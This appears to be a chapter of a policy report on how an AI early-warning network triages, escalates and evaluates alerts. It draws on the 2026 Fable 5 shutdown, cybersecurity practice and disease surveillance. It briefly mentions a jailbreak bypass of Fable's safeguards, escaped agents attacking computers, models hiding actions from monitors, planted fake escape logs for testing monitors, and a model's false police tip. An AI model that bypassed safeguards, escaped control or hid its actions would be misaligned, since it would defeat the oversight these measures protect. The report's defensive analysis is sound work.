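A central body that accepts a confidential report from a single site has to decide what to do with it before anyone else has checked it. This requires *triage* (sorting reports by urgency) and *escalation* (passing a case to someone with the power to take stronger measures).

### What happens to a report

The central body can handle most reports in seven steps:

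1. A duty officer logs the report, gives it a reference number and tells the site that it has arrived.
2. Analysts link it to any other reports of the same finding or event.
3. They rank it by how much harm the danger could do and how likely the report is to be right.
4. Another tester tries to confirm it.
5. The central body notifies the defenders who can do something about it.
6. An official with legal authority decides on any measures that defenders will not take by themselves.
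7. The central body stands the alert down once the danger has passed or turned out to be false, and tells everyone it had warned.

If harm is already under way, defenders need to hear at once, and confirmation has to come afterwards.

Analysts who miss a duplicate report can badly overestimate the danger. In the earlier illustration, one alarm from a test with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate raised the probability of danger from 1% to 15%. Three independent alarms would raise it to 98%. But if two companies pass on what a third has found, the probability is still 15%, even though the central body has received three reports. Analysts therefore have to ask everyone who reports whether they ran a test themselves or heard about someone else's.

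It also helps to score severity and confidence separately. A 5% chance of an attack on the power grid and a near-certain nuisance might both come out as "medium" on a combined scale, even though the first needs more testing and the second needs a routine fix.

An alert should include the conditions for ending it, such as two outside testers failing to reproduce the result. Otherwise officials have little reason to lift it, because they take the blame for lifting it too early, while most of the harm from a delay falls on other people.

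### A ladder of levels

The illustrative ladder below takes its percentages from the earlier example of how the consequences of a false alarm set the threshold for each response.

| Level | Evidence | Who decides | Time limit | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Chance of severe danger above 0.1% | Analyst on duty | 24 hours to rank the report, then a monthly review | Ask the site for missing details |
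| Provisional alert | Chance above 2%; one site is enough | Senior duty officer | 24 hours to decide; lapses after 14 days unless renewed | Private notice to defenders and steps that are easy to reverse |
| Confirmed alert | Chance above 17%, normally after a second independent test | Head of the central body, with the agency responsible for that risk | 72 hours after the second result | Lasting restrictions, urgent repairs or a halt to the project |
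| Emergency | Harm under way or likely within days | A named senior official with legal power to act | A few hours | Suspension of the model and a public warning |

If the person responsible misses a deadline, the case should go to the next decision-maker up. Otherwise an official could block a warning by not answering it.

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed something similar for the highest level of escalation in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). She wants a council of AI developers and senior security officials to meet weekly and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for recent incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Its classified assessment would go to a single White House official, who could order more government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this would not require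 a new agency or law.

A weekly council meeting is a good way to piece together weak signs from several companies, but it is too slow for provisional alerts, because a report that arrives just after one meeting would wait nearly a week for the next. The council would also include the companies whose models it discussed, so people who do not work for those companies should rank the individual reports.

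### A decision tree from cybersecurity

The 2024 plan for an American coordinator recommended adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws, *stakeholder-specific vulnerability categorisation* (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to one of four decisions instead of a numerical score. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guide* (2022) gives the questions and the possible answers:

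- Has anyone exploited the flaw? (No evidence, a public demonstration, or active attacks)
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack? (No or yes)
- How much control does it give them over the software? (Partial or total)
- How much does the software matter to essential services and public well-being? (Low, medium or high)

These answers can combine in 36 ways. Eighteen lead to Track, which means monitoring the flaw and fixing it on the normal schedule. Four lead to Track\*, which adds closer monitoring. Ten lead to Attend, which involves supervisors and a faster fix, and four lead to Act, which involves the organisation's leaders and a fix as soon as possible. For example, a flaw gets Attend if an attack has been publicly demonstrated, can be automated and gives total control, and the flaw's importance is rated high. The decision changes to Act once real attacks begin.

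CISA's decision tree would need changes to work for capability findings. All four routes to Act require active attacks, so a finding made before anyone had misused a model could never be rated above Attend, however severe the danger.

The tree also has no "unknown" option. CISA's analysts instead make the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which, according to the guide, requires reliable historical evidence. Little such evidence exists for AI. An AI version could allow "unknown" and treat it as the worse plausible answer when the response takes little effort, but require a test before any drastic action.

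| CISA's question | A possible question for AI |
|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | Has the capability appeared only in tests, outside a test or in a real attack? |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | Who can get access to the model, and how much skill do they need? |
| How much control does it give? | How much further does it take them than existing tools? |
| How important is the software? | How many people could it harm, and could anyone undo the damage? |

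The answers to the last question need numbers because, according to the 2024 plan, one person might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another might take it to mean 1,000.

Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. None of the criteria measures confidence that a report is correct, so a central body using the scale would need to score that separately.

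### What a second test adds

In the same illustration, 1,000 tests raised nine correct warnings and about 50 false alarms.

Suppose the central body has someone else retest each of these 59 cases, using an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. The second test catches 90% of the nine real dangers, or 8.1, and repeats 5% of the false alarms, or about 2.5. The predictive value rises from 15% to 77%, but requiring both tests to raise an alarm reduces overall sensitivity from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

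Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the central body runs the second test. The last column weights each false alarm at 1 and each missed warning at 50, as before. The third row uses the same test with a lower alert threshold. If scores follow bell curves, this gives the test a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 27%.

| Rule | Real dangers caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Predictive value | Total cost |
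|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the first alarm | 9 | 50 | 15% | 100 |
| Require a second alarm | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | 97 |
| Require a second alarm, with a lower threshold | 8.9 | 13 | 40% | 68 |
| Require a second alarm, but half the false alarms have a cause that fools both tests | 8.1 | 26 | 24% | 121 |

An equally strict second test hardly reduces total losses, because the extra missed warnings cancel out nearly all the benefit of fewer false alarms. A more sensitive second test reduces losses much more. The second test should filter out false alarms without missing real dangers, so it should dismiss a case only on clear evidence that the alarm is false.

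The last row shows why confirmation has to be independent. The second team should use different tasks and, if possible, its own tools. For a jailbreak, it should also try the same prompts on older models. If the older models give the same help, the jailbreak works but adds little danger.

A failed confirmation does not rule out a real problem. Of the roughly 48 cases that the second test does not confirm in the original example, 0.9 are real on average, or 1.9%, which is still almost twice the base rate. On the illustrative ladder, these cases would fall back to Watch.

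Confirmation also takes time. If defenders have eight weeks before others can match a capability, and a second test takes two weeks, waiting for the result uses up a quarter of their lead time.

### Alarm fatigue and provisional alerts

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less often, or more slowly, after many false alarms, and it can make an accurate but noisy network almost useless. Suppose, for simplicity, that defenders respond to alarms about as often as past alarms have proved real. If the central body passes on every first alarm, defenders respond to 15% of the nine correct warnings, or 1.4. If it passes on only those that an equally strict second test confirms, they respond to 77% of 8.1, or 6.2. With the more sensitive second test, which had by far the lowest cost before alarm fatigue was included, they respond to only 3.6.

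Real defenders don't follow such a simple rule, and they would probably look harder at a warning about a biological weapon than at one about a minor software flaw. Still, the example shows that the best confirmation rule depends on who receives the alarms and how they have learned to respond.

*Provisional alerts* let the central body warn defenders early without weakening trust in its confirmed alerts. In the example, defenders would receive 59 provisional alerts per 1,000 tests, and on average about 11 of these would be confirmed under the strict rule. Each provisional alert should include the estimated probability, an expiry date and a request for a small step, such as checking logs or delaying the release of a feature. If the central body says from the start that only about one in seven provisional alerts will prove real, the false alarms will not embarrass it.

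Provisional alerts work only if they look different from confirmed ones and go to few people. A power company, for example, does not need to hear about every alarming virology result. The central body should also withdraw false alerts openly, because defenders need to know how earlier warnings turned out to judge how far to trust the next one.

### How a warning took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in a little over a day. The case centred on Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and combining them into attacks.

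Anthropic first released Mythos in April through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations time to find and patch flaws in their own systems. The project started with 12 American technology and financial companies and then added about 40 software companies (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). This was much like the early access for defenders that the 2024 plan had imagined.

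Expanding Glasswing damaged the government's trust in Anthropic. The administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. Each extra partner can repair its own systems sooner, but also increases the risk that access will leak.

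On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether any of them had tested Fable themselves or were repeating Amazon's findings.

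Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### The two sides of the dispute

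In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had reacted to a narrow bypass, and said it had received only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

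Anthropic's later tests supported this account. Several less capable models found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

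Officials also had a serious argument, because Anthropic had itself said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the public, so Fable was acceptable only if its safeguards held. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable, and that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access.

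That argument justified a quick check and perhaps a short pause. It did not show that the bypass unlocked the skills that made Mythos dangerous, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern. On the published evidence, Amazon's report correctly identified a bypass, but officials treated it as proof of a much larger danger.

There were no clear conditions for ending the alert. Talks in Washington reached an impasse within days. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days offline. Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but nobody could test for this.

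In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also raises more false alarms, stopping harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### What a set procedure would have changed

Under a set procedure, Amazon would have sent its findings to a technical office on the day it told Anthropic. Staff there could have logged the calls from other companies and asked which companies had new evidence. They could then have tested Amazon's prompts on older models, which would probably have taken hours or days rather than weeks.

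The case would probably have qualified as a provisional alert. While testers checked the report, Anthropic could have blocked the reported technique or, if it could not do that quickly, briefly paused Fable. Once the testers found that older models gave the same help, there would have been little reason to keep Fable offline. If they had instead found a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful skills, the same procedure would have justified a much stronger response.

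A procedure would not have settled everything, because officials distrusted Anthropic for other reasons, including an earlier fight over military use of its models, and could still have gone straight to export controls. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". Only a law could have required the government to show its evidence and give the company a way to challenge it.

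The shutdown may also discourage future reports. A company whose phone call led to a partner's product being taken off the market might hesitate to make another. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. It argues for an AI threat fusion centre to build regular cooperation between them. Neither can judge the danger well alone, because intelligence agencies know which hostile groups are looking for dangerous skills and developers know which skills their models have.

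Hersman thinks biology will need such cooperation even more than cybersecurity does. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already share information about them. Biological attacks are rare, intelligence about them is highly secret, and government and AI companies have no established way to exchange it.

A fusion centre would improve the evidence, but it could make decisions harder to challenge. If the government's case relied on classified intelligence, a developer might again receive an order without learning the reason. The centre could reduce this problem by giving a few people at each company security clearance to see the evidence, and by leaving the power to restrict a model to a separate official.

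Anthropic has promised to fill some of these gaps, though only within its own company. It will give government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### What the health regulations teach

The International Health Regulations have run a comparable system for disease outbreaks since 2007. The countries are the sites, and the World Health Organization (WHO) is the central body. Annex 2 of the regulations asks a country to answer four questions about an outbreak or other health event:

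- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and new subtypes of human influenza. WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask a country to verify them. Its Director-General decides whether to declare an international emergency, after hearing from an expert committee.

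The rule is quick to apply because its questions are about risks and can be answered without proof. It would have required a notice to other countries about Fable 5, even if the bypass was minor. The model was available worldwide and the US directive cut off foreign users, so the answers to the last two questions would have been yes. Requiring a notice in such a case is reasonable because the notice is confidential and is only a prompt for other governments to look.

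Later reviews found that WHO struggled more with the next step. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, critics accused it of exaggerating a disease that was mild for most people. A 2011 review found no wrongdoing but faulted the lack of a consistent measure of severity. In 2014, WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after the outbreak became known, and an expert panel called the delay unjustifiable. WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, and an independent panel concluded that it could have done so about a week earlier. The panel also found that many countries then waited through February to see what would happen.

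The Ebola panel suggested an intermediate level of alert so that WHO could issue a warning without declaring a full emergency. The amendments that came into force in 2025 instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". An AI network would do better to include provisional alerts from the start than to add them after its first late alarm.

Countries learned that reporting a threat can hurt the country that reports it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from the region. A country that reports a dangerous AI model could likewise see other countries block its companies' products.

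### Warnings between countries

A dangerous model can affect people far from its developer, but AI has no international rule like Annex 2. The proposals of autumn 2026 are voluntary or unfinished.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argued in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that both governments first have to find out about incidents at home. No American federal law requires developers to report incidents. China's government has more power over its companies, but spreads it across several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best Chinese experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. Lee and Hedlin wanted the next round of talks, planned for November, to cover how to make the channel work.

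Secrecy is an even greater obstacle between rivals. A precise warning about a new cyber skill could teach the other side how to reproduce it, and a report of a failed safeguard could show where to attack. So the channel may work best for events already crossing borders, such as an escaped agent attacking foreign computers. A government could then share the agent's network addresses and how to stop it without revealing how the model works.

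Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a broader pilot on 28 October. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures and near misses, even when no law requires it. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and the details to record, then test secure ways of exchanging them. Wong said the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway, which co-hosted the meeting where he spoke, promised expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

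The pilot would add a source of warnings that developers do not control. But hospitals and banks that use a model can rarely see why it failed, so their reports would mostly help show that similar failures were happening in several countries.

On 9 November, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a text on the international security of AI. Libnanews (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. The French announcement named no start date or penalties. The directory could help researchers compare tests, but it would leave out sensitive results, which are usually the ones that matter most to an early-warning network.

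In September, twenty-two leaders called on governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Neither the United States nor China signed the call. Singapore has since proposed a United Nations convention on AI safeguards, and the UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December.

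Secrecy also affects allies. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the American directive covered every foreign national, and Anthropic's account of it mentions no exception for allied testers. A government that wants independent confirmation of an alarm should not exclude the people best placed to provide it. It could exempt named foreign evaluators in advance and share findings in stages. Every partner would learn the kind of danger and how to protect against it, but only cleared testers would receive the prompts or code needed to reproduce it.

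## How the performance of a warning network is measured

Disease surveillance has the most developed methods for judging whether a warning network works. In 2001, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published general guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems, and in 2004 it published a framework for evaluating how well they detect outbreaks early. Most of the measures in these documents suit AI, but some depend on knowing which dangers were real, and that is often harder to establish for AI than for disease.

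### What to score

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues, lists nine attributes of a surveillance system: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value, representativeness, timeliness and stability. The table below adapts the ones that best measure a network's results and adds lead time and cost.

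| Measure | How to calculate it | What the central body has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Real dangers that raised an alarm ÷ all real dangers | Which dangers the network missed |
| Predictive value | Alarms that proved real ÷ all alarms | How each alarm turned out |
| Lead time | Time from the warning to the harm or capability it warned of | When the harm came, or would have come |
| Detection delay | Time from the event to its discovery | When the event really began |
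| Reporting delay | Time from discovery to the notice | Two dates in the site's report |
| Completeness | Required items filled in ÷ all required items | The reports themselves |
| Coverage | Models tested ÷ all models that need testing, and the same for sites | A full list of models and sites |
| Cost per confirmed warning | Total cost, including false alarms ÷ alarms that proved real | What sites and defenders spend |

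The central body can calculate reporting delay and completeness from its own files. It may therefore be tempted to publish those two and say little about sensitivity and lead time, which matter more. Coverage is also hard to measure, because a developer may be using a model that the central body doesn't know about.

The 2004 framework measures completeness twice, when a record first arrives and again after a set time, such as 48 hours. This suits AI incidents well, since the network needs sites to send a short notice at once, even if they fill in the gaps two days later.

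*Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, also divides the total delay into stages, from a person's exposure to a disease to the start of the public health response. For an escaped agent, the stages might begin with its first unauthorised action and end, in turn, when the action is logged, software flags it, an employee understands the flag, the incident is reported, the central body checks the report and the defender responds. Timing each stage separately shows where a faster process would help.

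Cost per confirmed warning is easy to misread. German and colleagues describe a scheme in Kentucky in which officials actively asked for reports of hepatitis A. In 1983 the scheme cost $4,299 and found nine cases that the usual system would have missed, or $478 per case found. Officials treated those patients' contacts and prevented an estimated seven further cases, so the scheme cost $614 per case prevented.

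An AI network's cost per confirmed warning could change a great deal from year to year. Suppose a central body costs $8 million a year to run, plus $50,000 for each alarm it investigates. In a year with nine real alarms and 50 false ones, each confirmed warning costs about $1.2 million. If only three alarms are real the next year and there are still 50 false ones, the figure rises to nearly $3.6 million, even though the network has not become any worse.

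### Delay against false alarms

A network that raises the alarm more readily has shorter delays but more false alarms. An *activity-monitoring curve*, or AMOC curve, shows this trade-off, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and delay on the vertical one. Testers run an alarm rule on the same data at many alert thresholds and record, for each threshold, the number of false alarms and the average time from the start of a danger to the first alarm. A better network has a curve closer to the bottom left corner. The ROC curve described earlier leaves out time, so late and early alarms count equally.

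*Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001) recommended counting false alarms per unit of time. Defenders can understand this figure more easily than a percentage. According to *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, a daily false-alarm rate of 0.5% means about one false alarm every six months, and a rate of 0.1% means about one every three years.

The earlier CUSUM table gives four points on such a curve. At an alarm level of 2, the invented site raised about five false alarms a year and took 1.4 weeks to detect a real danger. At a level of 4, it raised one false alarm every two years and took 3.4 weeks. If a real danger arises once every five years, the lower level reduces delay by an average of 0.4 weeks a year and adds 4.7 false alarms a year. The central body should choose the lower level only if a week's delay does more harm than about 12 false alarms.

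Zheng, Gaff and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, used these curves to compare eight ways of finding patients with respiratory infections in the records of a veterans' health system in Maryland. They simulated an influenza epidemic as severe as the one in 1918 and added its cases to the real daily counts. They ran the test 52 times, each time starting the epidemic in a different week of the year. They counted an alarm as correct only if the real patients alone would not have set it off.

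One method used only the diagnosis codes that doctors had entered. The second required symptoms in the doctors' notes, plus either a diagnosis code or a prescription for cough medicine. If staff were willing to investigate false alarms covering 200 patients a year, the first method took 33 days to detect the epidemic and the second took 20. The second method found slightly fewer of the sick patients, 75% instead of 79%. But 49% of the patients it flagged had an infection, compared with 31% for the first, which made the epidemic easier to detect.

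A method that found 97% of sick patients did worse than one that found 79%, because it also flagged so many people without an infection. An AI developer could make the same mistake by tuning its monitors to flag as many suspicious actions as possible. The monitors would catch more individual suspicious actions, but the developer might take longer to notice that its agents had begun to behave differently.

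### Delays that leave out the misses

An average detection delay, like the one in the simulations by Bova and colleagues, leaves out the dangers that nobody notices. If one network detects all ten real dangers after an average of 12 days, and another detects only six of them after an average of five days, the second has the shorter average delay even though it missed four dangers.

*Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* deals with this problem by assigning a delay of 28 days to each missed outbreak. This raises the second network's average to 14.2 days and correctly ranks it behind the first. But with an assigned delay of 20 days, its average would have been 11 days and it would have ranked ahead. An evaluator should therefore choose the figure before seeing the results, or report the misses separately.

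Evaluators also have to decide how to measure detection delay when a false alarm is already active as a danger begins. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* counts the delay in such cases as zero. This rewards lucky false alarms, so the measured delay means little unless the number of false alarms is also reported.

The number of days before an alarm may also be a poor guide to the damage. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* therefore measures the share of an outbreak's cases that had already occurred when the alarm sounded as well. For an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, the equivalent would be the share of victims it had already reached. Whether an alarm after two hours is early or late depends on whether the agent has reached two of 50 victims or 45.

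### The 7-1-7 target

Public health agencies have also begun to set themselves deadlines. Under the *7-1-7 target*, proposed in 2021, they should detect an outbreak within seven days after it emerges, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection and complete the early response within another seven days. The early response includes up to seven actions, such as starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

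*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Larger studies followed in Liberia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) and Thailand (*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026). The last row of the table comes from *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) by the 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target.

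| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 events in five countries, 2018–22 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 134 events in Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| 1,435 events in Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease in 12 countries | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |

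Thailand did well at every stage but met the full target only half the time. If success at one stage had no effect on the next, its three success rates would multiply to 52% (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83), very close to the actual result. The same should happen in an AI network with several stages, because a warning has to get through all of them. *How 7‑1‑7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries*, a 2026 review of 1,680 outbreaks by the 7-1-7 Alliance, concluded that no health system meets the target every time.

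The results are a poor basis for ranking countries. In the five-country study, officials chose events that represented their main risks and had enough data, rather than a random sample. In Liberia's later study, 61% of the events were mpox, for which a single suspected case was enough to raise an alert. Liberia's higher score may therefore be due partly to the mix of diseases as well as to faster work.

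The 7-1-7 target also doesn't measure sensitivity, because an outbreak that nobody notices isn't counted. A country that found only its most obvious outbreaks could do very well against the target.

The reviews are most useful for finding out what went wrong. Bochner and colleagues recorded 41 causes of slow detection, and in 12 of them health workers did not know about or suspect the disease. In Thailand, a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp was detected late, and a review found that charity workers had contacted local health staff through the wrong channels. Officials then changed the rules for sharing data.

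AI agents can do a lot of damage in a week, so an AI network would need a limit for detecting incidents that is shorter than the seven-day one. Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the police. For a dangerous capability, the hardest date to establish is when it emerged. If the developer has kept earlier versions of the model, it can retest them to find the first one with the capability.

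### Dangers that nobody counted

According to Buehler and colleagues, finding the dangers a network missed requires another high-quality source of data. A health department can check hospital records, but no comparable records exist for AI.

Catastrophes are also too rare to provide a track record. If a severe danger arises every five years and a network catches both that arise in a decade, its sensitivity could still be as low as 22%. A network with that sensitivity would have about a 5% chance of catching both.

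When the CDC faced this problem with bioterrorism, Buehler and colleagues warned that a warning system's predictive value would stay close to zero as long as attacks were extremely unlikely. They suggested judging the system partly by how well it detected natural outbreaks, such as influenza or food poisoning. An AI network could likewise use minor control incidents as substitutes for severe ones. This would show whether reports moved quickly, but not whether the network could detect a model that was hiding its actions.

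### Estimating the total from two lists

The method used earlier to compare two incident monitors is called *capture-recapture*, and both CDC documents mention it as a way to estimate sensitivity. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents involving its agents, and outside researchers find 15. Six are on both lists, which implies a total of 50:

total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50

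The two lists together contain 29 different incidents, so the network has found about 58% of the estimated total and missed about 21. The estimate is rough because only six incidents appear on both lists. A 95% interval for the total runs from the 29 incidents already found to about 67.

The estimate is too low if the sources tend to find the same incidents. Suppose there are really 50 incidents, but the researchers are twice as likely to find one the developer found as one it missed, perhaps because both notice the agents that cause the most visible damage. The overlap would then be about nine, and the estimate would fall to 33. The network would appear to have found nearly 80% of incidents when it had found only about half.

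The estimate will be too high if the sources look in different places. If the developer mostly watches its test environments and the researchers mostly watch the public internet, the overlap might be only three, and the estimate would rise to 100. Analysts can also inflate the estimate by failing to recognise that two reports describe the same incident. One such mistake would reduce the overlap from six to five and raise the estimate to 60.

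A third source helps because analysts can then check whether two of the lists overlap more than they should. But no number of lists can account for incidents that none of the sources could have found. For example, a failed escape recorded only in logs that the developer has deleted will not affect any of the overlaps.

The same method could estimate how many dangerous skills or jailbreaks testers have missed in a model. Two teams would search without seeing each other's results and then compare lists. They should use different tools, or the overlap will be too large.

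### Planted cases and drills

An evaluator who plants a danger knows that it is there and can check whether the network detects it. Zheng and colleagues did this with their simulated epidemic. For AI, an evaluator could test a developer's monitors by adding records of an invented escape to its logs. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend that developers test their monitors. An evaluator could also give a site a model with a hidden skill, or test the office that receives reports by sending the central body a trial report.

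If a network catches all 30 cases that an evaluator planted to test it, its true miss rate could still be about 10%, because a network that misses 10% of cases has a 4% chance of catching all 30 (0.9^30). The evaluator would need about 100 cases without a miss to be similarly confident that the rate is below 3%, and about 300 to be similarly confident that it is below 1%. If the network missed one of the 30 cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 15%.

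These figures also assume that the cases are independent and resemble real dangers. Thirty copies of the same planted log entry provide little more evidence than one. Zheng and colleagues used the same epidemic throughout and acknowledged that it soon grew large enough for almost any method to find, so the methods had less room to differ. A good set of AI cases would therefore include faint signs as well as obvious ones, and some that arrive at night or during a holiday. It would also include harmless cases that look dangerous. Without them, a network that raised the alarm at everything would catch every planted danger, and its false alarms would not be counted.

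Testing each stage alone can make a network look better than it is. If monitors flag 90% of planted incidents, staff report 80% of those flagged and the central body passes on 90% of the reports, defenders hear about only 65%. Some drills should therefore run from the first log entry to the defender's response.

Unannounced drills give the most realistic results because people pay closer attention when they expect a drill. But a few officials need to know about each drill so they can stop it before a defender shuts down a real service. The central body should also keep planted cases out of its ordinary statistics and tell participants afterwards what they missed.

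### Scoring dated predictions

The central body can also review how its past alerts turned out. This works only if each alert gave a probability, a clear description of the danger and a date for checking it. Otherwise the central body can reinterpret a vague warning once it knows what happened.

One test is the *calibration* of the probabilities. About a fifth of the alerts given a 20% chance of danger should prove real. Another common measure is the *Brier score*. For each case, analysts square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it was not. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. If a forecaster gave ten alerts a 20% chance each and two proved real, the score would be (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10, or 0.16.

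The Brier score can greatly understate the value of warnings about a rare danger. In the earlier illustration, ten of 1,000 cases were dangerous, and the tests caught nine of them with about 50 false alarms. If the central body assigned a 15% chance of danger to each case that raised an alarm and a 0.1% chance to each of the others, its Brier score would be about 0.0086. An office that ran no tests and gave every case a 1% chance would score 0.0099, only slightly worse, but it would raise no alarms and miss all ten dangerous cases. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed danger as 50, the office's errors would total 500, compared with about 100 for the tests. The central body should therefore report this weighted total as well as the Brier score.

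Reviewers need to retest some of the models that did not set off alarms, because retesting only those that did would reveal false alarms but no missed warnings. They could retest every model that scored just below the alert threshold and a random sample of the rest, using better tools than the original testers had. Buehler and colleagues similarly wanted health departments to record how they discovered each known outbreak, including those they noticed late or only in retrospect.

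### When the danger never appears

If defenders act on a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been false or the response may have worked. McClelland (2026), of the global health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, writes that countries' successes against outbreaks may not make headlines. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Success stories* include a series called "Epidemics That Didn't Happen". Such stories are worth collecting, but some of the outbreaks might have died out without a response.

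Counting every alarm without a disaster as false would penalise a network for warnings that help prevent disasters, and the network could improve its score by warning people too late to act. Suppose ten of its 20 alarms warn of real attacks. If defenders ignore them all, ten attacks follow, and the network's measured predictive value (the share of alarms followed by an attack) is 50%. If defenders prevent eight of the attacks, the figure falls to 10%.

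The opposite rule, counting every alarm that no disaster follows as a disaster averted, is no better, because no evidence could then show that the central body was wrong. The central body should instead look for evidence of the danger itself and give each alarm one of five labels.

| Label | When to use it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An independent test found the danger, or harm followed | Real |
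| Averted | Defenders removed the danger, and evidence from before then shows that it was real | Real |
| Refuted | Later tests ruled out the danger or found an error in the first result | False |
| Unresolved | The checking date has passed and the evidence fits either explanation | As a range |
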